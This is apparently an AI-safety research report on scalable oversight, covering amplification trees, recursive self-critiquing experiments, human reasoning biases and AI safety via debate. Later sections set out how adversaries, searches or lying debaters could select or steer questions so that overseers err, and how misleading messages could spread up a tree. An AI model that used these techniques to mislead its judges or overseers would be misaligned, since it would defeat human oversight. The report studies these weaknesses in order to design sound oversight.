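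The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, so people can judge the root question fairly consistently after 12 hours of reading. The experiment didn't directly test how often labellers who had read only the lower summaries would have picked the same winner. That test would have measured how much reliability people lose when they judge from the lower summaries alone.

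Labels from the upper part of the tree added little. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every depth. The tasks may be so alike that practice at the bottom carries over to the top, or people's labels near the root may have been too noisy to help. Wu and colleagues also suspect their training settings and can't rule out a bug, since their last model, trained on still more labels from the full tree, got worse at every level.

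### An answer, a critique and a critique of the critique

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. If a critique makes an answer easier to judge, a critique of that critique might make judging easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with people at every level of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025).

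Two participants each answer a multiple-choice exam question and explain their reasoning. Another participant reads both answers and writes a critique, which says what is right or wrong with them, and then picks an answer. The next participant reads two such critiques, along with the answers they critique, and also picks an answer. On two of the tests, the researchers added one more level in the same way.

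The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They had 20 minutes per question at each level. Each of the five tests had 64 questions, taken from Chinese exams in English, mathematics, Chinese and general reasoning. The cells below give the percentage of correct answers, average confidence from 1 to 5, and average time in minutes.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critique | One level higher |
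|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 3.1, 18.4 | 58.1%, 3.3, 17.0 | 60.9%, 3.5, 15.8 | 67.2%, 3.8, 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 3.2, 14.6 | 82.5%, 3.9, 14.6 | 90.6%, 4.0, 15.5 | 93.8%, 4.0, 14.1 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 3.8, 17.8 | 78.7%, 4.0, 13.9 | 84.4%, 4.1, 10.3 | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0%, 3.9, 16.7 | 75.0%, 4.2, 16.0 | 79.7%, 4.3, 15.0 | – |
| Civil service exam | 69.7%, 3.8, 16.3 | 84.4%, 4.0, 15.5 | 85.9%, 4.0, 12.6 | – |

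Accuracy went up at every step on every test. Except in mathematics, people also got faster each time, although they had more to read.

### The same effort spent on votes

The higher levels also involve more work. A critique of a critique draws on two answers and two critiques, so with the final judgement it takes five people's work. Those five people could instead each answer the question and take a vote, or two could answer and three could write critiques, with the majority of the three deciding. Wen and colleagues calculated how well both alternatives would have done.

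| Test | One answer | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques | Critique of critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Most of the improvement from critiquing a critique disappears when the comparison is a vote instead of a single answer. In mathematics, a critique of a critique beats a single answer by 24 points but the better of the two votes by only 4. In Chinese reading, it doesn't beat the vote. Across all five tests, its advantage over voting is about four questions out of 320.

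The highest level, which takes seven people's work, looks slightly better. It beat the best vote for the same effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, or only two or three questions on each test. Participants got 43 English questions right, up from 39 at the level below, and 60 mathematics questions, up from 58. Even if the English gain came from four new correct answers and no question went from right to wrong, luck alone would produce that result one time in sixteen.

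The judges did more than count the four earlier opinions, though. They got 91% of the mathematics questions right, and would have got 81% if they had always followed the majority.

### An easier question, or a better-informed judge

Wen and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds one level further up. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the question hardly changes between levels. Everybody has to answer the exam question, and accuracy measures whether they get it right. Wen and colleagues didn't score people on whether they could tell a sound critique from a faulty one.

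One example in the participants' guidelines shows that the critiques may add little beyond pointing to the right line in a text. The exam question asks which of four options does not show the value of traditional crafts, according to the text. One participant chooses the farm tools. Another chooses the medical pottery and quotes the text, which mentions only kitchen pottery. Both critics point to this quotation, and so do the people who judge the critics. Once somebody finds the right line, everybody at the levels above can settle the question by reading it.

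This is useful, and it is close to Wen and colleagues' explanation that critics have already found the important steps. It would also account for the shorter times in Chinese reading. But it makes the higher levels easier by giving people better information, and we learn little from it about whether people are good at questions about critiques. A judge could do well by answering the questions they know and siding with the more convincing critic on the rest.

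A simple control would separate the two explanations. One group of judges would see two answers and two critiques, and another would see four independent answers, which take the same effort to produce. If both groups did equally well, the critiques would have helped no more than two extra answers. It would also help to record each judge's view before they read anything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) did this for debate and found that people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

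### When a model writes the lower levels

Wen and colleagues then replaced everybody except the final judge with a model. They used two versions of Qwen2.5, a small one with 7 billion parameters and a larger one with 72 billion, on harder mathematics and English questions. Both models were better at these than the participants, whose accuracy was as follows:

| Test and model | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critique | One level higher |
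|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People's accuracy improved most when they first saw the model's answers. After that the pattern was much less clear, and in three of the four rows accuracy fell at the highest level. In ten of the twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the model's output from one level below, which was what they were judging. At the highest level, however, they led by at most 4 points, and in one case they were slightly behind.

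Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Working alone, participants rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 5 in English, where they got a third of the questions right, and 2.2 in mathematics, where they got 44% right. With the small model's English critiques, their confidence at the highest level rose slightly while their accuracy fell by 3 points.

The choice of questions also favoured the method. The researchers left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because the answers would all have been the same. That makes sense for studying disagreements, but it excludes the cases where people most need to be reliable. When a model always makes the same mistake, the judge sees two wrong answers and several layers of critique that probably support them.

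In another experiment, without people, a 7-billion-parameter model acted as the final judge. Extra layers of critique generally helped when a larger model had written them. When the judge was stronger than the model writing the critiques, it did better by criticising the answers directly. So whether another level helps seems to depend on which model wrote the levels below.

### Easier work and better judgement

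No one seems to have directly replicated the human experiment yet, and the later studies with people stop at one layer of critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper based on an AI-written critique. All four found this easier than an ordinary full review. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

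All four had read the same critique, so their closer agreement may not mean better judgement. If the critique overlooked a serious flaw, they would probably all have overlooked it too. The paper warns that a detailed critique can shape people's judgements through the issues it selects. Two critiques offer some protection against this if they have different writers, as in the exam experiment, but less if the same model wrote both.

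It also matters that the exam questions had definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about such a subtask even after it is separated from the larger question. The paper leaves open how often subtasks like this are easier to judge than the whole. In its review of earlier work, *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise notes that the benefits of collaborating with AI depend heavily on the task.

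### Three levels up

Both experiments reach about three levels. In one, people judged summaries three levels above the text of a novel, and the only evidence of how reliable their judgments were is that they agreed with each other less when the material was poor. In the other, people judged critiques three levels above an answer. They became a little more accurate when other people had written the critiques, and mostly less accurate when a model had. Extending either trend to level ten would be unwise.

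Testing critiques at level ten would take relatively little time. Each new level adds only two pieces of work per question, so ten levels require 21 pieces per question. At 15 minutes each, 64 questions would take about 340 hours, a small fraction of the time needed for one full ten-level tree. However, the final judge would need more than 20 minutes because they would have 20 earlier contributions to read.

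Such a judge would still be in a much better position than an overseer deep in an amplification tree, because the judge could go back to the exam question. In a test closer to the overseer's situation, judges would see only the last two critiques, without the exam question or the answers, and decide which critique is sounder.

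## How people reason about abstract and unfamiliar questions

Neither Ought nor OpenAI went deep enough into an amplification tree to show whether people are worse at answering deeper questions. The nearest substitute is about sixty years of psychology experiments that gave people abstract and unfamiliar problems with known answers.

### Rare bugs or a small safe region

In a 2018 discussion, Wei Dai compared human values with machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Christiano asked what this added to the familiar point that people behave badly on some inputs. Wei Dai replied that he used to think of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

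If failures of human reasoning are rare bugs, the questions in an amplification tree can drift a long way without running into many of them, but if people reason sensibly only within a small region of questions, almost any drift leads out of it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick judgements of value to be "horribly wrong" outside the environments they live in now. But people can also reason explicitly, which should let them notice when their intuition has failed. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the ones people evolved in, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very similar to their training images.

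Wei Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two conflict. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, or if a person is confident enough in one to override the other. He also expected some arguments to be extremely persuasive but wrong, and Shah agreed on balance. Explicit reasoning helps less with skills people can't explain, such as translation, Wei Dai's example.

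Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong about an alien situation, when there is nothing else to judge them by. Puzzles in logic and probability avoid this difficulty because they have correct answers. They also test Shah's safeguard, because people have time to reason explicitly about them.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known puzzle of this kind in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants have to choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule.

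The rule is false only if some card has a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other. The D card and the 7 card could each be like that. The second letter isn't a D, so its card can't break the rule, and the 3 can't either, whatever is on its back. The right choice is therefore D and 7, but in the first four studies only 4% of people made it. Most chose D and 3, or D alone.

People do much better when the rule is about what someone is allowed to do, such as "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Most then see that they should check the beer drinker and the underage person. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments of three kinds. The columns use the original puzzle's letters and numbers to label the matching cards in the other versions.

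| Kind of rule | Experiments | D | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday, such as how people travel to a place | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| What people are allowed to do | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages exclude participants who made a choice other than the four in the table, so they overstate how well people did. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants chose correctly, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those counted in the table.

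The beer version is less abstract than the original puzzle, but it also changes the task, so it doesn't show that people fail the original because it is abstract. Participants take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, instead of finding out whether the rule is true. Everyday rules are the better comparison, and they raise the success rate by only ten percentage points. Much of the remaining improvement may come from asking people a different question. Familiarity mattered for some rules about permission, such as one about postage on letters, but not for all of them.

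### Fifteen theories of one mistake

Psychologists still disagree about why people choose the wrong cards. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a supplement to the full meta-analysis, sorts the theories into those based on meaning, formal logic, rules for particular subjects, rules of thumb, probabilities and neural models. One rule of thumb is to pick the cards the rule mentions. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue instead that people sensibly choose the cards likely to be most informative, given how common the things the rule mentions are in real life. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird thought that people look for examples that fit the rule, and that only some go on to realise that counterexamples matter.

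Ragni and colleagues tested whether people choose each card separately. If they did, their combinations of cards would be fairly hard to predict. In the experiment with 351 people, the combinations had an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 2.8 bits. In 10,000 simulations with separate choices, the average entropy was 3.13 bits, and none was as low as 2.8. So people choose cards in combinations, which rules out several theories.

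In *50 years of the selection task*, Khemlani (2018) reports that the full meta-analysis eliminated most of the rival theories and favoured an updated version of Wason and Johnson-Laird's theory. Critics reply in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) that this model often fails to fit the data, and that the data can't determine its parameters. They think psychologists are still far from narrowing down the theories.

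The theories make different predictions about questions deep in a tree. If Oaksford and Chater are right, the mistake is a good habit applied to an artificial puzzle, and people might do well on real questions of the same form. If people just pick whatever the question mentions, they will go wrong whenever it leaves out the important case. Until researchers settle the dispute, designers can't infer from the card task how people will handle a new kind of question, so they have to test people on it.

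Voting also can't remove these mistakes, because many people make the same ones. In the abstract version, "D and 3" is about twice as popular as the right answer, so a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer. Feedback works better than voting. In a version where people made repeated choices and saw the result each time, they switched from looking for examples that fit the rule to looking for examples that would break it. An overseer deep in a tree often gets no such feedback.

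### One medical test in two forms

A change of wording can make a problem much easier even when the subject stays the same. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use an example about breast cancer screening. In terms of probabilities, a woman of forty who goes for routine screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. If she has it, the chance of a positive test is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. She tests positive. The chance that she has cancer is

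$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8%. In an earlier study, 95 of 100 doctors had put it between 70% and 80%.

The same problem can be stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8%.

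Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the first calculation. Each student solved every problem twice, once with probabilities and once with frequencies, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right, apart from slips in arithmetic. A short version of each problem gave the two figures needed for the final division.

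*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found the same advantage on average. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) gives the success rates from the published meta-analysis. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports another experiment, which tested people in business.

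| Study | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, full version | 16% | 46% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, short version | 28% | 50% |
| McDowell and Jacobs | 4% | 24% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, with visual aids | 26% | 47% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |

Three quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems when their only help is that the numbers are given as natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of them turn the counts back into probabilities and then fail to solve the problem.

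Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think frequencies help because human minds evolved to keep track of counts. Others think frequencies help because they show which group is part of which. They expect anything else that shows this to work as well. Some later studies that Fenwick and colleagues review fit the second explanation better. Advanced medical students who saw all the groups in a tree diagram solved 73% of problems stated in probabilities, compared with 80% of those stated in frequencies. When asked how likely someone is to both have cancer and test positive, people often did better with probabilities.

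Most fourth-graders found exactly the right answer to problems of this kind when the frequencies were shown as rows of small pictures, which let them see which people to count. The children had much less experience with medical tests than the doctors who were wrong by a factor of ten, so unfamiliarity can't be the main obstacle.

### Easy subquestions that nobody asks

A tree could do this rewording itself. Someone given the screening problem might ask how many of 1,000 women have cancer, how many of those test positive, how many of the women without cancer test positive, and what share of all the women who test positive have cancer. Each subquestion takes one line of arithmetic. The card puzzle splits equally well into four questions of the form "Could anything on the back of this card show that the rule is false?"

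The hard part is thinking of these subquestions. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study, the most common mistake across both versions was to work out only how many women both have cancer and test positive. In the full version, that meant multiplying 1% by 80% to get 0.8%. Other people answered 80%, or subtracted 9.6% from 80%. Their arithmetic was correct, but they left something out. An overseer who makes the first mistake never asks about the healthy women who test positive, and perfect answers from the levels below wouldn't reveal the omission.

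These experiments therefore give more reason to worry about how people split questions than about how they answer primitive ones. A test of only primitive questions would miss this problem, so testers would also have to give people whole questions from the middle of the tree and look at what they ask next.

### Pictures altered to fool a network

Shah said his colleagues had discussed whether people have adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a system fail, and that they usually had vision in mind. Experiments suggest that people do, though the effect is weak. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several neural networks, then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to give the wrong answer the researchers had aimed for.

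In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants could look for as long as they liked. They picked the copy altered to look like a cat to a neural network more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256.

A network may confidently call a slightly altered picture of a vase a cat. A person still sees a vase and only leans slightly one way when forced to choose. This supports Shah's view that people fail much less badly than networks on inputs this close to familiar ones. But the lean is consistent, so someone could exploit it. The experiments also provide little evidence about drift, because the altered pictures are almost identical to ordinary ones, whereas deep questions may be unlike anything people normally answer.

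### When concrete details mislead

Concrete content can also make people reason worse. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Of the conclusions that didn't follow, people accepted 71% of the believable ones and 10% of the unbelievable ones. Replacing the subjects of such an argument with letters removes the belief that misleads people.

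Politics can have a similar effect. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed more than a thousand Americans a small table of results. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for others, the same numbers showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly, but they read the handgun table correctly much more often when the correct answer suited their politics.

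An overseer who is asked only to compare two ratios can't favour a side, because they don't know what the sides are. Meta-execution can hide the subject in this way by using pointers. This would be a clear improvement for the handgun table, since people need only its four numbers to answer correctly.

However, a strong reaction to the content is sometimes the only warning that a line of reasoning has gone wrong. In a related 2018 discussion, one commenter gave the example of a grand theory of society in which a class of people must be killed to bring about a golden age, and said they would trust their gut feeling that this is wrong over the theory. An overseer asked whether [plan A] or [plan B] scores higher on [criterion] would have no such feeling. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted far outside it.

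Shah's example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation method, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He had already known that it was very unpleasant, but he apparently learned something from the experience that he hadn't learned from descriptions.

Abstracting away a question's subject is safe when the question already contains everything needed to answer it, as with the handgun table, but risky when people would have used the subject to fill in missing information, as with the "rich kids" in Ought's film experiment. "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" seems to be one of the risky cases.

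### What a puzzle can show about a tree

The failure rates above come from puzzles that psychologists kept studying because people did so badly on them, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often people get abstract questions wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that anybody can write problems that make people look rational or foolish. Estimating an error rate for depth ten would require a sample of questions from that depth.

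The puzzles also differ from subquestions in ways that could make them either harder or easier. Participants usually work alone and without preparation, while an overseer might have a manual and can ask for help. But a puzzle normally states everything needed to solve it, and a subquestion may not.

The puzzles show that drift could make a tree less reliable without making anyone worse at any particular question. Suppose that overseers see only abstract rules and rules about permission, and that they get 81% of the abstract ones wrong and 36% of the others, as in the meta-analysis. If 1% of the questions near the root are abstract, overseers get 36% of all the questions there wrong. If half the questions further down are abstract, they get 59% wrong. Drift towards easier questions, such as single-digit sums, would make the tree more reliable.

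### How long training lasts

People can learn to avoid these mistakes, at least when reasoning about probability. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After learning to turn probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could.

Fenwick and colleagues review several teaching studies that followed students for longer. In one, students who learned to put numbers into Bayes' theorem went from almost no correct answers to about 60%, but fell to about 20% five weeks later. Students who learned to draw the frequencies reached 75–90%, and their scores stayed high. In another, medical students had one hour of teaching. Two months later, 47% of those taught frequencies solved the problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

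Using the formula can work as well as using frequencies. In a Korean study, medical students reached about 86% correct with either method, and those who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it as with frequencies. After brief instruction in frequencies on simple cases, people could also solve 73–81% of more complex ones, though these were still recognisably problems about tests and diagnoses. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, those who had been better at mathematics beforehand gained the most.

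In the same 2018 discussions, Christiano expected to need both training and designs that tolerate the remaining mistakes, because he thought most human weaknesses couldn't be removed. Training works best on mistakes that people have already identified and can recognise in a new question. Identifying them can take a long time, and psychologists needed years of experiments to describe the mistakes people make on the four-card selection task.

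Practice may matter as much as the course. When researchers offered students money for remembering the formula, about 70% still got the answers right after five weeks, and some said they had studied it again. Overseers would automatically get this practice on any kind of question that turns up under thousands of different roots, but almost none on a kind that turns up once in a million.

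## Deep questions chosen or shaped by an adversary

Psychologists found the card puzzle and the screening problem by looking for questions that people get wrong. An adversary could look for such questions in the same way, then try to get them in front of an overseer in an amplification tree. A search inside the tree could also find them and pass them to an overseer by accident. Overseers who rarely err on questions that come up by chance may therefore err often on questions selected by an adversary or a search.

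### Ideas that could turn an overseer

David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, argued in 2022 that an HCH tree could run into dangerous questions without any outside adversary. A very large tree explores far more ideas than humans have had time to consider, so its overseers may meet some that nobody has learned to resist. Udell worries that such an idea could change an overseer's goals and make them stop answering in good faith, which counts as an attack in Christiano's sense. The overseer might then send misleading replies up the tree.

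Political ideologies show that some texts can do this to some people. Udell thinks a carefully chosen researcher in a professional frame of mind could mostly resist them. He takes threats more seriously. In his example, an overseer uses an automated theorem prover to look for flaws in a theory, and it returns a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of the overseer unless he acts in a certain way. Searching through all possible strings of text would be even more dangerous. Almost all of them are nonsense, but Udell expects a few short ones would change a person's goals, because evolution didn't make human brains secure against every input.

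Udell proposes several safeguards. A rulebook could forbid unrestricted searches and tell overseers to refuse questions about politics. If messages were very short, an overseer converted by an argument couldn't pass on the whole argument. Extra copies could read the overseers' records and remove anyone who seemed to have changed sides, at roughly double the cost. He concludes that the problem is tractable, though he expects a tree with these safeguards to be too expensive to compete with other AI systems.

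One reader replied that a short message can work by making the overseer above ask a question whose answer continues the argument, so it doesn't have to convert anybody by itself. Another asked about outsiders with powerful searches of their own, who could write an innocent-looking message that leads some overseer inside the tree to produce the harmful question. Udell answered that he had pictured a world where no such outsider could reach the tree. That is a strong assumption for a system that takes questions from the public.

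### A reply that climbs the tree

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of HCH, described how harm could spread even if every overseer means well. Somebody deep in the tree ignores their question and instead argues that the person at the root urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, the overseer above passes the message on, and so does the next. Large trees produce many such messages and overseers must choose which to forward, so the ones that reach the root are those that people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true.

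Suppose messages start at depth ten, and each overseer passes on an ordinary message half the time. About one in a thousand ordinary messages reaches the root. A few messages are unusually gripping, and overseers pass those on 90% of the time, so about 35% of them reach the root. Even if gripping messages start out a hundred times rarer than ordinary ones, they make up 78% of the messages that reach the root, although nobody in the tree was trying to select them.

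Wentworth adds that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more likely to spread. A reader of Udell's essay similarly suggested that some patterns of thought repair themselves, because a person who receives a slightly garbled version restores it before passing it on. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people would spread badly by this standard. The patterns that spread well would probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, and would be harder to recognise as attacks.

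The scenario requires replies long enough to hold an argument and overseers willing to forward something they didn't ask for. If an overseer asks how far apart two towns are and a program accepts only a number as the reply, the message goes no further. Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch out for such messages, but he wasn't confident that would be enough. He would be more optimistic if they could run experiments, because the results could contradict a persuasive argument.

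### Why most mistakes don't add up to a plan

Christiano addressed a related worry a year before Udell's essay, when someone asked in his online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2021), whether overseers might pursue their own aims instead of answering their questions. He mostly didn't consider this a major issue. He expected the overseers to be a real workforce who would discuss difficult cases with the people running the project and would have to make few value judgements. Some of their mistakes would be systematic and worse than random ones, but he thought such mistakes fell far short of turning the tree against its users. He also thought most errors wouldn't contribute to any large-scale pursuit of a goal inside the tree.

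This seems right for ordinary biases. An overseer who always undervalues the future will distort a transit plan and a pension scheme in the same direction, but this doesn't give the tree an aim of its own. Wentworth's scenario is a possible exception, because selection can give unplanned errors a direction. Christiano made an exception too. He thought the important question was whether outputs could make overseers behave harmfully if machine learning had optimised them heavily enough.

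He also said that designers would collect human answers to the kinds of questions that matter, so that the system would not have to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. His reassurance depends heavily on designers doing this.

### A test on the wrong questions

Suppose that one ordinary question in 10⁹ breaks an overseer, and that such questions are 100 times more common deep in a tree. One deep question in 10⁷ then breaks the overseer. If a tree has *n* deep nodes and the questions are independent draws, the chance of meeting at least one such question is

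$$1-(1-10^{-7})^n \approx 1-e^{-n/10^7}$$

which is about 63% for a tree with 10⁷ deep nodes. Someone who used the ordinary rate would have expected 1%.

| | At the ordinary rate | At the deep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that break the overseer | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁷ |
| Chance that 10⁷ nodes include one | 1% | 63% |
| Number expected in a test of 10⁸ questions | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance that the test finds none | 90% | 0.005% |

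Testers who asked 10⁸ ordinary questions, the most they could ask, would miss the problem about nine times in ten. If they asked the same number of deep questions instead, they would almost certainly find the problem, provided they recognised it.

The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and it applies only to questions that make people fail. If deep questions are mostly simple sums, the ratio could be well below one. At a ratio of 0.01, the tree would have a 0.01% chance of meeting a question that makes people fail, and the ordinary test would overstate the risk.

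### How a search produces the strange questions

So far, this report has assumed that each question comes up by chance at some fixed rate. Udell compares reading library books at random with reading books that somebody has picked to convert you. Even if the library is the same, the picked books are much more likely to change your mind.

An overseer can create the second situation with a reasonable request, such as "Find the most convincing argument for building this dam." Suppose one candidate argument in a thousand contains a subtle error that makes it more convincing than any sound argument. An overseer who reads one candidate at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing such an error. If a program picks the most convincing of 100 candidates, the chance rises to 9.5%, about 95 times as high. With 10,000 candidates, it is 99.995%. This happens even though the overseer didn't intend to mislead anyone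 and the program wasn't designed to.

Testing deep questions helps less here, because the mix of questions changes whenever the search improves. Suppose the error is rarer, at one candidate in a million. Testers using a program that compares 100 candidates would see it in only one trial in 10,000. A later program that compares a million candidates would find it in 63% of trials, so the testers' results, though accurate for the old program, would be nearly useless for predicting errors with the new one.

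An adversary who can try out questions on a copy of the overseer is in an even better position. If the overseer gets one in a billion ordinary questions wrong, finding such a question by chance takes about a billion attempts, but the adversary can then ask it as often as they like. If they could put it at every node, questions the overseer gets wrong would be a billion times more common than usual. The overseer's error rate on ordinary questions would then affect only how long the search took.

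### Two opponents and one path

Debate deliberately uses an adversary. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

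In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, without listing every consideration about beaches, weather and prices. A debater who could have done better on another path should have taken it. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can see who won without understanding the moves.

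In a ten-level tree with three branches at each node, the judge considers only one of the 59,049 bottom questions, so the judge is much less likely to meet a dangerous one by chance. But the debaters choose the path, and a liar will try to steer towards a question that the judge gets wrong while the honest debater tries to steer away from it.

The opponent can also make up for a weakness of amplification, which relies on a person to think of the useful subquestions. In the screening problem, people often forget the healthy women who test positive. An opponent who could win by mentioning them would have a strong reason to. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the part that writes subquestions to choose ones that expose inconsistencies in the answers. The overseers would then routinely face questions that an opponent had chosen.

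Some of these questions would contain terms the judge has never seen. *AI safety via debate* describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". The judge may still be able to check whether the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept, but people often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training people, and finding out which questions nobody can judge with confidence.

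They also say that debate isn't meant to solve distributional shift, and that other methods will have to deal with it. Their main concern is whether debate makes the problem worse.

### Six pixels chosen to win

Their experiment was the OpenAI game with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained one judge on six random nonzero pixels from each image and another on four. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could pick misleading ones.

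Each debater was a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and had full access to the judge. In one version the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, and in the other it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
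| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first two columns of percentages are the fairest comparison, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. In the last column the judge compares only two digits, but the liar can use whichever of the nine possible lies works best.

Adversarial selection made the pixels very unlike the judge's training data. If a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, there are about 14 billion ways to choose six, and the judge trained on fewer than 4 million examples in total. If the debaters always ended up with the same six, that view of the digit would be 14 billion times more common than in training, and the bound based on the density ratio would guarantee nothing.

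Accuracy rose anyway, mainly because half the pixels came from a debater who wanted the judge to get the right answer. Random pixels are often uninformative, while the honest debater could choose the most informative ones. The liar could show only real pixels and, after committing to "8", couldn't switch to "3" when the evidence favored it. In later image experiments, an agent with no opponent made the judge's answers less accurate, which suggests that having a second debater matters more than whether the individual pixels are real.

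The debaters also took turns, and going last was an advantage. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, an honest debater won 68.4% of the time when going second but only 51.0% when going first, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

Debate made the judge more accurate on average, but the liar still found and used a consistent weakness. On random pixels the judge's mistakes were spread over many digits, while the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible, because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater therefore couldn't show the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

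### How few errors a liar needs

A judge's error rate doesn't show how much a liar can achieve, because the location of the errors matters as well. Suppose two debaters take turns choosing one of three branches for ten levels, with the honest debater going first. To force a mistake, the liar needs a wrong answer to be reachable whatever the honest debater does. The honest debater makes five choices among three branches, so

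$$3^5 = 243$$

errors in the right places are enough. That is 0.4% of the 59,049 bottom questions.

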